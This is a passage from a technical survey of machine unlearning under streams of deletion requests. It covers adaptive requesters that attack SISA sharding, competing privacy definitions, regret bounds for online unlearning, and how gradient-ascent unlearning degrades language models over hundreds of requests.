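The 1/√n term comes from learning from a limited sample, and the other term comes from the noise. To keep the noise term from dominating, ρ must be at least about √(p/n), which is 0.02 for 100,000 records and 50 parameters. The bound then allows retraining for about one request in three. With ρ = 0.001, retraining is rare, but the noise term is about 22 times the sampling term. These figures ignore constants, but they suggest the method suits models with very many records per parameter.

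It also needs far more storage than the model itself. Every block stores its exact sum and its noisy sum, and every single-record block also stores the parameters at that step. For the message service, this is about 25 million numbers for a model with 50 parameters.

The tree produces exactly the distribution that retraining would, but only if people choose their requests independently of the algorithm's random choices. SISA's random shards depend on a similar assumption, which can fail once people have seen the released models.

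## Requests that depend on the released models

Deletion requests are independent of an algorithm's random choices if the whole list is fixed before training starts. Once the service has released a model, later requests may depend on those choices, because the choices affect the model and people may request deletion because of what the model shows about them.

Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, give the example of security researchers who publish an attack that identifies a certain group in the training data, whose members then ask for deletion. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a user, Alice, who tries a new language model, finds nothing about herself and leaves her data in. A few weeks later, after the developer has processed other people's deletions, the model starts to output her personal details, and she asks for her data to be deleted. Deletions can have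 this effect. In an experiment by Carlini and colleagues, which Cianfarani and Cohen cite, removing the records most exposed to attack made other records more exposed.

### The requester and the system

Gupta and colleagues model the stream as an exchange in rounds. The system trains its models and publishes something about them, ψ₀, which may be the parameters or only some predictions. In round t, a requester chooses the next record to delete,

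uₜ = Req(ψ₀, u₁, ψ₁, …, uₜ₋₁, ψₜ₋₁),

and the system updates its models and publishes ψₜ. Req can be any rule, and it stands for everybody who might ask for deletion. The requester is non-adaptive if the rule ignores everything published, so that the whole list could have existed in advance. Otherwise its requests are adaptive.

The guarantee has to hold for every requester. Except with probability γ over the sequence of requests, it demands that for every event S

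P(updated models ∈ S | u₁, …, uₜ) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained models ∈ S) + δ.

The inequality is one-sided because Gupta and colleagues want to prevent an observer from becoming confident that the service did not retrain, but don't mind if the observer becomes confident that it did.

Older proofs fail at the condition after the vertical bar. Let r stand for the algorithm's random choices, such as which record goes into which shard. If the requests are fixed in advance, knowing them gives no information about r, so each remaining record is still equally likely to be in any shard. Adaptive requests can contain information about r. For example, if users delete every record in shard 1, all the remaining records lie in the other shards, which a fresh random division would almost never produce.

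### An attack on SISA

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. The dataset contains two copies of each of n different records, and the service divides the 2n copies at random among three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the correct label for a record in its shard and "unknown" for any other. The service publishes only the models' majority vote.

With probability 2/3, the two copies of a record fall into different shards, so two of the three models output the correct label and the vote is right. If both copies fall into the same shard, "unknown" wins by two votes to one. The requester then deletes every record that the vote gets right. Only pairs that share a shard remain, and the system gets all of them wrong. Retraining would reassign the remaining records to shards, and the vote would then be right for about two thirds of them.

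With 30 pairs, about ten remain. A fresh division keeps the two members of every remaining pair together with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000, but after these deletions they are certain to be together. Ignoring δ, ε would have to be at least 11. With 300 pairs it would have to be about 110, so no fixed ε is large enough for every dataset.

The requester needs to see only the first released model to carry out the attack. This requester counts as non-adaptive under Cianfarani and Cohen's looser definition, which lets it choose its full list of deletion requests after seeing that model. A developer who lets the public try a model, collects deletion requests and then processes them in one batch is therefore also exposed.

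Lookup tables and duplicate records are artificial, so Gupta and colleagues also attacked ordinary neural networks. They trained SISA with two or six shards on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). This time, the shard models were public. Networks tend to be overconfident about images they have trained on, so the attacker guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of its correct label. The attacker then deleted every image that seemed to belong to the first half of the shards, which was about half of the data.

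The researchers tested whether the models from the targeted shards were less accurate, on average, than the others. After retraining with a fresh division into shards, this would happen in half of all runs. They repeated each experiment 300 times, then added noise to the gradients during training until the 95% interval for this proportion included one half.

| Data | Shards | Shard guessed correctly | Runs in which targeted shards did worse | Same, with noise | Accuracy lost to noise |
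|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 65.5% | 94.7–98.7% | 49.3–60.7% | 4.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 30.3% | 89.0–95.2% | 49.0–60.3% | 5.2 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 59.7% | 97.6–99.9% | 49.7–61.0% | 6.3 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 24.8% | 81.9–89.9% | 47.7–59.0% | 3.9 points |
| MNIST | 2 | 54.0% | 92.7–97.6% | 49.7–61.0% | 1.3 points |
| MNIST | 6 | 20.1% | 84.9–92.2% | 49.3–60.7% | 6.0 points |

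The attack works even when the guesses are poor. On MNIST with two shards of 6,000 images, an attacker who is right 54% of the time leaves about 2,760 images in the targeted shard and 3,240 in the other. That small imbalance made the targeted model the worse of the two in about 95% of runs.

Modest noise made the attack much weaker but did not stop it, although Gupta and colleagues say that it breaks the attack. All six intervals with noise include 50%, but they are centred between 53% and 56%. Pooled, the 1,800 runs give about 55%, which is four standard errors above 50%.

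### Hiding the random choices

Gupta and colleagues prove that one remedy is to publish only outputs that are differentially private with respect to the algorithm's random choices. Ordinary differential privacy limits how much an output depends on any one person's record. This version limits how much all the published outputs together depend on any one of the m independent random draws in r, such as the draw that fills one shard, and it need not protect the training records.

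The requester computes the requests from what the system publishes, so the requests are just as private. Differential privacy then limits how much anyone can learn about r from the requests. Apart from a small failure probability, seeing them makes no set of random choices more than e^ε′ times as likely as before. The service can therefore reuse its guarantee for fixed requests and add ε′ to its ε. If the outputs are private at level ε₀ with a negligible δ, then ε′ is of order ε₀²m, and the failure probability is of order

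e^(−ε₀²m/2).

Lowering either the failure probability or ε′ raises the other. Ignoring constants, a failure probability of 1% requires ε₀²m to be about 9.2, and an ε′ of 9.2 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10,000. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem gives no useful parameters in most realistic settings, and hope that later work will improve the constants.

The version of SISA covered by the theorem fills the shards independently, so each record enters each of k shards with probability 1/k. With 20 shards, 36% of the records are in no shard at all. Among 100,000 records, a few are likely to be in seven, and a requester who finds them can force the service to retrain seven shards per deletion instead of the average of one. The service answers each query with a noisy majority vote, adds up the privacy loss, and retrains with new shards when the total reaches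 a set limit. With a limit of 0.5, a loss of 0.01 per answer and δ = 10⁻⁶, the service must retrain after 22 answers, which is far too often for a spam filter.

### Are one-step updates already safe?

Gupta and colleagues count deterministic methods as safe without this remedy, along with methods that use only random numbers drawn after the request. The version of Descent-to-Delete that keeps a hidden state is an example. It computes its clean parameters deterministically, and its error bound holds for every possible sequence of deletions. It also adds new noise to each release, so a requester can't learn anything about that noise from earlier releases.

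The error bound must cover the worst case, because an adaptive requester can look for the records for which the update has the largest error. The rate of kp/n² that Rubinstein and Hopkins proved is an average over randomly chosen records, so a service that set its noise according to that average would lose its guarantee.

Gupta and colleagues also list the method of Guo and colleagues as safe, but that method does not meet their criterion. Its only noise is the random vector b in the training loss, which the service draws once, before any request. At the fitted model w₀, the gradient of the loss without this noise is exactly −b. Anyone who has w₀ and knows the data can therefore compute b and choose requests that depend on it.

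Suppose the service fits the mean of 1,000 numbers by least squares, with a random term b in the loss. The fitted value is the mean minus b/1,000. The one-step update is exact, so for a fixed request the method matches retraining with ε = 0. Suppose also that the possible values of b are divided into 1,000 equally likely ranges, and the requester deletes record k if b lies in range k. Given that request, b is certain to lie in range k, whereas the new b drawn in retraining lies there with probability 1/1,000. The guarantee then requires an ε of at least 6.9, and a second request of the same kind would double that.

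The method is unsafe against adaptive requests whether the retrained model used for comparison draws a new b or keeps the old one. If it keeps the old b, the example does no harm, but for logistic regression the update leaves a gradient residual that b is meant to mask. A requester who has worked out b from the first release can subtract it from the gradient at the second and see the residual exactly. Adding new noise to the finished parameters at each release, as Descent-to-Delete does, would fix this.

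### When exact retraining still reveals the deleted record

Chourasia and Shah argue that resembling a retrained model is the wrong goal when deletion requests are adaptive. Suppose a service publishes the exact sum of its records and recomputes it after deletions. It holds −2, 2 and a third record, which is either −1 or 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion; otherwise, everyone with a positive number does.

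If the third record is −1, the sum is −1, people with negative records delete them, and the new sum is 2. If the third record is 1, the sum is 1, people with positive records delete them, and the new sum is −2. An observer who knows how people react can tell from the new sum alone whether the deleted third record was −1 or 1, because its value determined which other records were deleted. The service still meets the adaptive definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0, because it retrained exactly and used no random choices.

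Chourasia and Shah's general proof uses a median and a requester who can also replace records. The requester reads the median from the first release and writes copies of it over other people's records. After 12 replacements, the median stays the same with a probability of at least 99.9% when the owner of the original record deletes it. They argue that the requester could copy the record only because an earlier release had revealed it. This answers the objection that the copies are at fault and not the algorithm, since deleting a message cannot remove other people's quotations of it.

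The biased coin flips described earlier show that hidden state can leak a deleted record over many releases. The construction in Chourasia and Shah's proof of this is weaker than they suggest. It publishes a noisy count and secretly adds the number of deleted records that had some property, divided by the number of requests so far. One deleted record therefore shifts release j by only 1/j. They show that the largest possible likelihood ratio grows without limit, but very large ratios are extremely rare. With ε = 0.1, an observer who sees infinitely many releases would guess right only about 53% of the time.

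Their own definition forbids hidden state and drops retraining as the reference. For every requester and every request t that deletes a record x, there must be some random procedure π such that the release Rₜ is close to

π(D₀ ∖ {x}),

with closeness measured by a Rényi divergence of at most ε. (They replace records instead of removing them, to keep the size of the dataset constant.) In other words, someone who never had x, but who knew how people react, could have produced nearly the same release. The exact sum fails this test, because nobody can work out who would leave without knowing x.

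Chourasia and Shah prove that a service can meet the definition by combining two weaker properties. It needs a deletion guarantee at level ε₁ for fixed requests, and each release must be differentially private at level ε₂ for the records still in the data. Against a requester who reads p releases, the guarantee is then

ε₁ + pε₂.

With ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.01, this is 0.5 for a requester who reads 40 releases and 20.9 for one who reads all 2,080 releases in the message service's year. Noisy gradient descent that starts from the last release meets both requirements. For convex losses, the number of steps needed to reach ε₁ depends on the ratio ε₂/ε₁ and the curvature, but not on how many requests came before.

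Some privacy for the remaining records is also necessary. Suppose an attacker can test whether a given record is in the data, and the test says yes 50 percentage points more often when the record is there than when it isn't. Chourasia and Shah show that if such tests work on both the original and the updated model, a requester can use them to pass on information about a deleted record, and an observer of the later release can then detect that record with an advantage of at least 25 percentage points. This privacy protects people's records, whereas the remedy of Gupta and colleagues only has to protect the algorithm's random draws, so a service can have either without the other.

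### The risk to people who stay

Cohen and colleagues find this definition both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because it rules out a public message board. Suppose someone deletes Alice's message, then deletes Bob's if Alice's mentioned Bob and Charlie's if it didn't. A procedure that never saw Alice's message cannot know whose message to delete next. The definition is too lenient because π may use the records of everyone who stays, so it does not directly limit what a deletion reveals about them. It also applies to each release separately, so it permits leaks that appear only when someone combines two releases.

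Their main concern is an attacker who owns some of the records and uses deletion requests to learn about the others. Besides the attack with marker records described earlier, they adapt one from Jain and colleagues. The service counts how many times each number from 1 to n appears in its data, then publishes how many of those counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Changing one record changes the published total by at most 1, so a single noisy release can be both private and accurate.

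The attacker owns 3n copies of every number, and someone else may own one more copy of each. To learn how many of the numbers 2, 5 and 9 other people hold, the attacker deletes two copies of each. The number of copies left, divided by 3, has a remainder of 2 if someone else holds a copy and 1 otherwise, so the published count of numbers with remainder 2 is the answer. The attacker then deletes one more copy of each to prepare for the next question. After about n questions, the attacker can reconstruct nearly everyone else's data, unless the answers contain errors of order √n. The attacker can choose all the questions in advance, so a guarantee that holds only for fixed requests does not prevent this attack.

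Experiments have found a milder leak from ordinary models. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that an attacker who can query a model before and after unlearning learns more about which records are still in the training data than from either model alone. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* attributes such failures to defining unlearning by comparison with retraining, which determines the outputs but doesn't limit what they reveal.

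Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects people whose records remain in the dataset. An attacker who sees the first model and then has records deleted must learn nothing about the remaining records beyond what follows from that model and the deleted values. Exact sums satisfy the definition because the new sum follows from the old sum and the deleted values. For example, deleting 3 and 4 from a sum of 50 leaves 43. The median of the five ages does not satisfy it, because nobody can derive the new median of 34 from the old median of 40 and the deleted age of 67. The definition has versions for fixed and for adaptive requests. It does not protect people whose records are deleted, because it treats their values as known.

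### Which recent guarantees allow adaptive requests

Kuang and Xia's guarantee covers adaptive requests, both for fresh noise and for the random walk. It compares the full sequence of releases from a service that updates with the full sequence from one that retrains, where both use the same noise rule and the same rule for choosing deletions. Each service applies the deletion rule to its own releases, so different people may leave. For example, if Ana leaves whenever the filter's score for her record passes some threshold, a slightly different release can change her decision, and the guarantee still holds.

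Their proof takes the releases one at a time. If both services have published the same models so far, the rule gives both the same next request. Their next releases then differ only by the approximation error or, in the random walk, by the latest change in that error. Fresh noise hides this difference at some level μₜ. As before, the squared levels may add up to at most μ², but this limit must now hold along every possible history. With high probability, the error bounds hold for all permitted sets of deletions at once, so a requester cannot find a set that breaks them. But the standard of comparison is still retraining, so the service that publishes exact sums would pass, and Chourasia and Shah's objection applies.

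Other recent results, including Koloskova and colleagues' guarantee for neural networks, exclude adaptive requests. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* assumes that the requests, including their sizes and privacy levels, are independent of every released model. Benarroch and colleagues give two reasons for this assumption. The first is that with adaptive requests, the usual definition for a sequence no longer has a clear meaning, and a deleted record's safety can depend on how well the service protects the records it keeps. The second is that their counterfactual reference would be hard to interpret, because without Ana's data the releases would have been different, and other people might have reacted differently.

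Cianfarani and Cohen observe that definitions of unlearning remain popular even when they assume that deletion requests are fixed in advance. For the message service, that assumption fails as soon as someone leaves because the filter hid an important email, since the request then depends on what the released model did.

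## Total error when new data arrives between deletions

A spam filter in use gains training records as well as losing them, because new messages arrive every day. The best possible filter therefore keeps changing, and one updated with little computation may always be slightly behind it. People use every version of the filter, so the total error over the year, which is measured by regret, matters as well as the error of the latest model.

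In round t, the service uses the model wₜ, and a new record arrives with loss fₜ. Let w*ₜ be the best model for the data that the service may use at that point. The regret after T rounds is

[f₁(w₁) − f₁(w*₁)] + … + [f_T(w_T) − f_T(w*_T)].

Here T counts all rounds, including those without a deletion, and k is the number of deletions.

Suppose one service's weekly gaps are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, while another's gap is 0.1 every week. After five weeks, the first service has the better model but the higher regret, 0.775 compared with 0.5. If both patterns continue, the first service's regret never exceeds 0.8, while the second's reaches 5.2 after a year.

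The total error can therefore grow in proportion to T even when the error at each step is bounded. This happens with CoSU, whose excess loss levels off but recurs at every request. Researchers in online learning, the study of models that learn from one record at a time, look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round tends to zero.

### Letting later data weaken a record's influence

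The standard method is online gradient descent. In each round, the model takes one gradient step on the new record's loss:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇fₜ(wₜ₋₁).

The algorithm's regret over T rounds grows as √T for convex losses and as log T for strongly convex ones. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, these rates give 100 for convex losses and about 9 for strongly convex ones.

*Online Learning and Unlearning* (Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal, 2025) adds deletions to this method. Its "passive" learner takes the usual step in every round and adds Gaussian noise only in deletion rounds. It does not try to remove the deleted record, because later steps have already weakened that record's influence.

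To size the noise, compare the real run with one that skips round u, when the deleted record arrived. The two runs are identical before that round. In round u, the real run takes a step of length at most ηᵤM, where M limits the length of any record's gradient, and the other run stays where it is. If each later step multiplies the distance between them by at most c, the distance at the deletion in round τ is at most

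c^(τ−u) ηᵤM.

The noise is proportional to this distance. For the i-th deletion, Hu and colleagues also multiply the noise's standard deviation by i^0.6, which keeps the combined privacy loss finite no matter how many deletions follow.

The guarantee covers the whole sequence of models from one deletion to the next. This sequence must be close, in Rényi divergence, to the sequence from a run that skipped every record deleted so far. The proof assumes that the data stream is fixed in advance and that the timing of deletions is public.

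Models released before the deletion have no such protection. In a learning round, anyone can subtract one release from the next and divide by the step size to get the new record's exact gradient. If someone saved the two releases from the round when Ana's record arrived, they can still compute its gradient after the record is deleted.

### What the regret bound includes

Hu and colleagues choose the comparison model in hindsight, as the best one for the data of all T rounds minus the records deleted so far. For strongly convex losses with curvature of at least κ and step size 1/(κt), they give a regret bound of

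(M²/κ)(log T + 2k² + N),

where N is the cost of the noise. They find that N shrinks exponentially with the time between a record's arrival and its deletion.

That last claim is wrong, because it uses a value of c that is correct only for one large, constant step size. With steps of 1/(κt), round t shrinks the distance only to 1 − 1/t of its previous value. For the numbers 2, 4 and 9 again, with the loss ½(w − y)², the steps produce the running mean, which is 2, then 3, then 5. A run that skips the 4 ends at 4.33. The published formula gives c = 0 for this loss and so adds no noise, which means anyone could tell the two runs apart.

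The method is easy to repair. Multiplying the correct factors from round u + 1 to round τ gives u/τ, so the distance at the time of deletion is at most M/(κτ), whichever record is deleted. Scaling the noise to that distance restores the guarantee, and for a fixed number of deletions the regret still grows only as log T.

The 2k² term is also larger than necessary. It accounts for how much the comparison model moves between deletions, and the proof bounds the length of each interval by T rounds, even though all the intervals together last only T rounds. Counting each round once reduces the term to 2k.

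Suppose the message service receives a million new records and makes its 2,080 deletions, both evenly spread over a year. Its model has 50 parameters, and ε = 1. In units of M²/κ, the 2k² term in the published bound is 8.7 million by itself, though no model's regret could exceed 2 million. With both corrections, the bound is about 5,400, of which 15 comes from learning, 4,160 from the moving comparison and 1,250 from noise. Discarding the model at each deletion and starting again would hide the deleted records perfectly, but the bound would be about 15,000.

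For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the distance between the runs may never shrink. The regret can still grow as √T if the total loss rises at least quadratically away from its minimum, but deleting early records adds more regret from noise because the steps were longest when those records arrived. At round 10,000, deleting a record from round 10 adds about 500 times as much regret from noise as deleting one from round 5,000.

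Hu and colleagues also describe an "active" learner, which stores the data. An online model may be far from the minimum, so at each deletion the learner first runs gradient descent on all the data seen so far and then applies Descent-to-Delete.

The active learner needs more computation than the paper's comparison suggests. With 10,000 records, 100 deletions, a largest curvature 100 times the smallest and other constants set to 1, each deletion takes about 970 gradient steps, and every step uses all the records. Replaying the stream without the deleted records takes a single pass and needs no noise. The active learner's regret bound also requires all losses between two deletions to reach their minimum at the same point. For the squared loss above, every number that arrives between two deletions would have to be the same.

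### Low regret does not hide a record

Without its noise, the passive learner is ordinary online gradient descent and ignores every deletion request. In the example, this lowers its regret bound from about 5,400 to 4,200, but the learner no longer hides the influence of deleted data.

For example, suppose 1,000 numbers have a mean of 5, and someone deletes a 10. The correct mean is now 4.995. A service that keeps publishing 5 has an excess loss of 0.0000125 per round, or 0.125 over 10,000 rounds, but anyone who knows the other 999 numbers can still work out the deleted one from it. A service that only ever publishes an untrained model hides every record, but its regret can grow in proportion to T.

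A regret bound therefore needs a separate proof that the deleted records are hidden. Hu and colleagues state the two guarantees separately.

### Deletion as a shift in the data

*Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies regret to neural networks and to streams that contain only deletions. Its method, SAFE, updates the network without going back to the original training data. It treats deletion as a shift in the data distribution and estimates what a retrained model would predict for the deleted records.

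For example, suppose a filter is trained on 800 spam and 200 legitimate messages, and 100 of the legitimate ones are then deleted. The share of legitimate messages falls from 20% to 11%. If the original filter gave a deleted message a 50% chance of being legitimate, adjusting for the new shares lowers that to 33%. SAFE also adjusts for changes within each class, using Gaussian curves fitted to random projections of the data.

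It then takes one step of fixed length η from the original parameters:

wₜ = w₀ − ηgₜ/‖gₜ‖ + noise.

The direction gₜ combines two gradients at w₀. The first is the gradient of the loss on the remaining data, which the service gets by subtracting the deleted records' gradients from a stored total. The second moves the predictions for deleted records towards the estimates. To compute the second, the service must keep all the records that people asked it to delete.

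Shen and colleagues state a regret bound of O(√T + V_T), where T now counts requests and

V_T = ‖w*₁ − w*₀‖ + … + ‖w*_T − w*_{T−1}‖

is the total distance that the retrained model moves. If each of the message service's 2,080 deletions moved it by 0.002, V_T would be about 4.2. For a neural network it could be much larger, because each retraining may end at a different minimum.

The bound cannot hold in general. Without the noise, wₜ always lies at distance η from w₀, and η shrinks as 1/√T. Suppose the first request moves the retrained model by 1 and later requests leave it there. V_T is then 1, but SAFE's model stays almost 1 away from its target, so the regret can grow in proportion to T. The proof also uses an inequality that requires convexity, which the theorem does not assume, and omits the noise when summing over the rounds.

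The proof that SAFE hides deleted records is one sentence citing the standard result for Gaussian noise. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the theorem requires adding noise with variance 4.8W to every parameter, where W is an upper bound on the norm of the whole parameter vector. That much noise would ruin a network with millions of parameters, so the experiments almost certainly used far less.

In those experiments, Shen and colleagues made 20 deletion requests, each for 400 random images. On CIFAR-10, SAFE's test accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 87.0% for Unroll and 85.0% for CaMU, two batch methods that use the remaining data. SAFE took 2.55 seconds per request, about a fifth as long as the next fastest method. The table compares SAFE with retraining, using averages over the 20 requests.

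| Images | Retrained: new images | Retrained: deleted images | SAFE: new images | SAFE: deleted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 91.8% | 88.3% | 92.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 42.5% | 42.7% | 42.2% | 47.7% |

A retrained network recognises deleted images about as well as new ones, since it has trained on neither. SAFE's network does better on the deleted images, by 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on TinyImageNet, which suggests that it still retains some information about them. On the remaining TinyImageNet images, SAFE's network had an accuracy of 49.6%, compared with 75.6% for the retrained network.

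### A logarithmic bound with opposite steps

*Mo' Memory, Mo' Problems* (Stewart, 2025) considers streams that mix new data and deletions. To learn a record, the algorithm updates the model with a step based on that record's gradient and an estimate of the inverse Hessian. The estimate comes from a few recent steps, so it needs far less memory than a full Hessian. To delete a record, the algorithm takes the same kind of step in the opposite direction and adds noise. A running budget limits the number of deletions before retraining.

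Stewart's regret bound is of order

(M²/κ) log T + kMσ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. It assumes strongly convex losses, bounded gradients, a bounded set of parameters and a Hessian estimate that stays within fixed limits. For a fixed total privacy budget, σ grows as √k, so the second term grows as k^1.5.

The comparison model is the best single model for all T records, including the deleted ones. A second theorem lets the comparison model change over time, which adds a term like V_T to the bound, but this theorem leaves out the deletion noise.

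The first theorem includes the regret from noise only in the round when the service adds it. In a running mean, noise that shifts the value by 1 at round 1,000 still shifts it by 0.5 at round 2,000, because each new record has little weight by then. With the loss ½(w − y)², that shift eventually adds about 500 to the regret, while log T is about 7 at T = 1,000. The repaired passive learner avoids this problem because its noise shrinks as 1/τ.

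Stewart scales the noise to the largest possible deletion step, but a certificate requires a bound on the distance between the updated and retrained models, and the proof does not give one. The only experiment trains the model on a stream of handwritten digits and deletes none of them.

### Removing a record during training

*LMCleaner*, a method presented at ICML 2026, removes unwanted text from a language model while the model is still training. Qiao and colleagues trace a record's influence through every later training step, whereas LMCleaner traces it only through a short window of recent steps and masks the rest with calibrated noise. LMCleaner ran more than 100 times faster than competing methods and preserved the model's general abilities.

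The window can be short if influence fades quickly. If each step reduced it by 2%, 1.8% would be left after 200 steps and 0.03% after 400. But in the recursion of Qiao and colleagues, influence does not fade in directions where the loss is flat, and it grows where the loss curves downwards. The noise has to cover any influence the window leaves out. LMCleaner guarantees that the cleaned model behaves as if it had never seen the text, but this does not by itself limit regret.

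The influence of data that the model should keep also fades. In *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026) study models that learn tasks in sequence and may have to delete whole tasks. When such a model learns a new task, a penalty of strength λ holds its parameters near their previous values. If the new task's loss has curvature of at least κ, training on it multiplies the influence of earlier tasks by at most λ/(κ + λ).

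With κ = 1 and λ = 1, at most 0.1% of a task's influence is left after ten more tasks. Hiding a deleted task then takes little noise, but the model has lost most of what it learned from the old tasks it should retain. With λ = 9, up to 35% is left, so the model retains more, but hiding a deleted task takes more noise. If κ is negative, as it can be for a neural network, the factor exceeds 1 and old influence may grow.

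The order of training can also affect the result of unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) studies linear regression with so many parameters that the loss has flat directions. If two models learn the same data in different orders and then take the same unlearning steps, the gap between their predictions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An unlearning rule that does not use the order of training therefore cannot, in general, make both models match the same retrained model.

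## Repeated unlearning in language and image models

The earlier error bounds do not cover language and image models, because their losses are not convex. Retraining such a model for comparison also usually takes too much compute. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, put the compute needed to retrain the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 at about 150,000 GPU-hours.

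An unlearning update to a language or image model is a short fine-tuning run. The service starts from the previous model, wₜ₋₁, and takes perhaps a few hundred gradient steps on the data to be forgotten, often mixed with a sample of the data it keeps. Researchers then test the result for two failures, a loss of general ability and the return of forgotten content. Both need measuring, because a model that produces only noise would pass any test of forgetting alone.

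### Gradient ascent has no stopping point

The simplest update is gradient ascent. Training lowers the loss on a text by making each next word more probable, and gradient ascent reverses this by raising the loss on the deleted text.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability p, and let s be the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The loss is −log p, and its slope in s is −(1 − p). One ascent step of size η therefore changes s to

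s − η(1 − p).

The step is 0.05η at p = 0.95, 0.5η at p = 0.5, and almost η near p = 0. Gradient ascent therefore takes larger steps as it lowers p, unlike ordinary training, whose steps shrink as it succeeds. Because the loss has no upper limit, gradient ascent then continues with steps of almost η.

No single level of loss is the right stopping point for unlearning every deleted answer, because a model retrained without those answers can still predict some of them from the remaining data but not others. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, found that the retrained model's loss varied widely from one deleted answer to the next. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model learns these by fine-tuning and must then forget some of them, so retraining only requires repeating the fine-tuning without the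 deleted answers.

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, after it unlearned 400 of the questions in a single batch. Overlap is the share of the reference answer's wording that the model reproduces, measured by ROUGE-L.

| Method | Overlap, deleted answers | Overlap, remaining answers | Gibberish on deleted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0% |
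| Retraining | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| NPO | 0.29 | 0.32 | 24% |
| DareU | 0.41 | 0.80 | 4% |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model in one pass over the data, so this kind of collapse does not require a long stream of requests. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) shortens the steps as the deleted answers become less probable than they were under a reference model. But if the service takes its latest model as the new reference at every request, this slowing starts over each time.

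DareU, the paper's method, replaces the loss with a reward. A small classifier, trained to identify whose data an answer resembles, scores the model's answers. Reinforcement learning then makes answers that resemble the deleted data less likely. The classifier gave a string of repeated words a score of 0.28 and a retrained model's fluent wrong answer 0.006, so the model can score lower with fluent wrong answers than with gibberish. To handle a stream of deletion requests, the service would have to keep this classifier, which was trained on everyone's data, including data since deleted.

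### Why the second request does more damage

Gradient ascent takes larger steps as the probability of the data falls, so one request can also affect the next. Suppose Ben's messages resemble Ana's, and unlearning hers lowers the probability of his from 0.95 to 0.5. When Ben requests deletion, the first ascent step on his data is ten times as long as it would have been without Ana's request, although there is less left to forget.

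*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this cascading degradation. It proves that, for a logistic model with two similar datasets, gradient ascent moves the parameters farther when it unlearns a dataset second than when it unlearns that dataset alone.

They also tested it on a language model, using NPO together with ordinary training on retained data to unlearn five groups of TOFU authors in turn. Before each later group was unlearned, the model already gave that group's answers a much lower probability than at the start. They then unlearned each group independently, starting from the original model every time, and matched the two procedures so that they forgot about equally well. The model lost more general ability per group under the repeated updates, and the losses grew as the sequence went on. This is good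 evidence that the requests interact.

### From five requests to three hundred

Most experiments stop at about five requests. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) continued to 300 in *FIT to Forget*. They wrote 600 texts with the help of GPT-4o, covering personal information, copyrighted work and harmful content, and fine-tuned several models on them. Separate copies, fine-tuned only on the texts to be kept, served as the retrained reference.

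With plain gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, accuracy on both deleted and retained texts fell sharply within 25 requests. Removing data in a single operation did little harm in the same test, unlike in Lu and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different models, training settings and amounts of data, and gradient ascent is sensitive to all three.

Xu and colleagues summarise each model in two scores. Let F be the geometric mean of three measures on the deleted texts: the probability of the right answer, the overlap in wording and the accuracy per token. Let F* be the same quantity for the reference model. The forgetting score is

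max(0, 1 − |F/F* − 1|),

and the ability score applies the formula to the retained texts. If F* is 0.4, an updated model with F = 0.5 and one with F = 0.3 both score 0.75. This penalises forgetting too much as well as too little, but a low score does not tell you which of the two has happened.

| Method, on Llama-3-8B | 60 requests | 180 requests | 300 requests | Exam score after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
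| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 24.4 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained texts | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.55 / 0.48 | 62.2 |
| NPO, held close to a reference model on retained texts | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 61.2 |
| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 62.2 |
| O³ | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.63 | not tested |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 65.6 |

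Each pair gives the forgetting score, then the ability score. The exam is MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, on which the reference model scored 66.0. ALKN is Wuerkaixi and colleagues' method. O³ leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small module, which a detector switches on for questions that resemble deleted data.

After 300 requests, the model updated by plain gradient ascent scored no better than chance on the exam. FIT did best only in the longer runs. After 120 requests, it did worse than ALKN and O³ on both scores, so a test that stopped there would have ranked the methods differently.

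The second row is the most surprising. Gradient ascent combined with training on retained texts had nearly ruined the model by the sixtieth request, but the scores then rose for the rest of the stream, probably because every update also trained the model on retained data, which repaired some of the earlier damage. Convex updates that use the full gradient correct old error in a similar way. Here, however, nothing limits how bad the model may get before it recovers, and a service would have released the badly damaged versions too.

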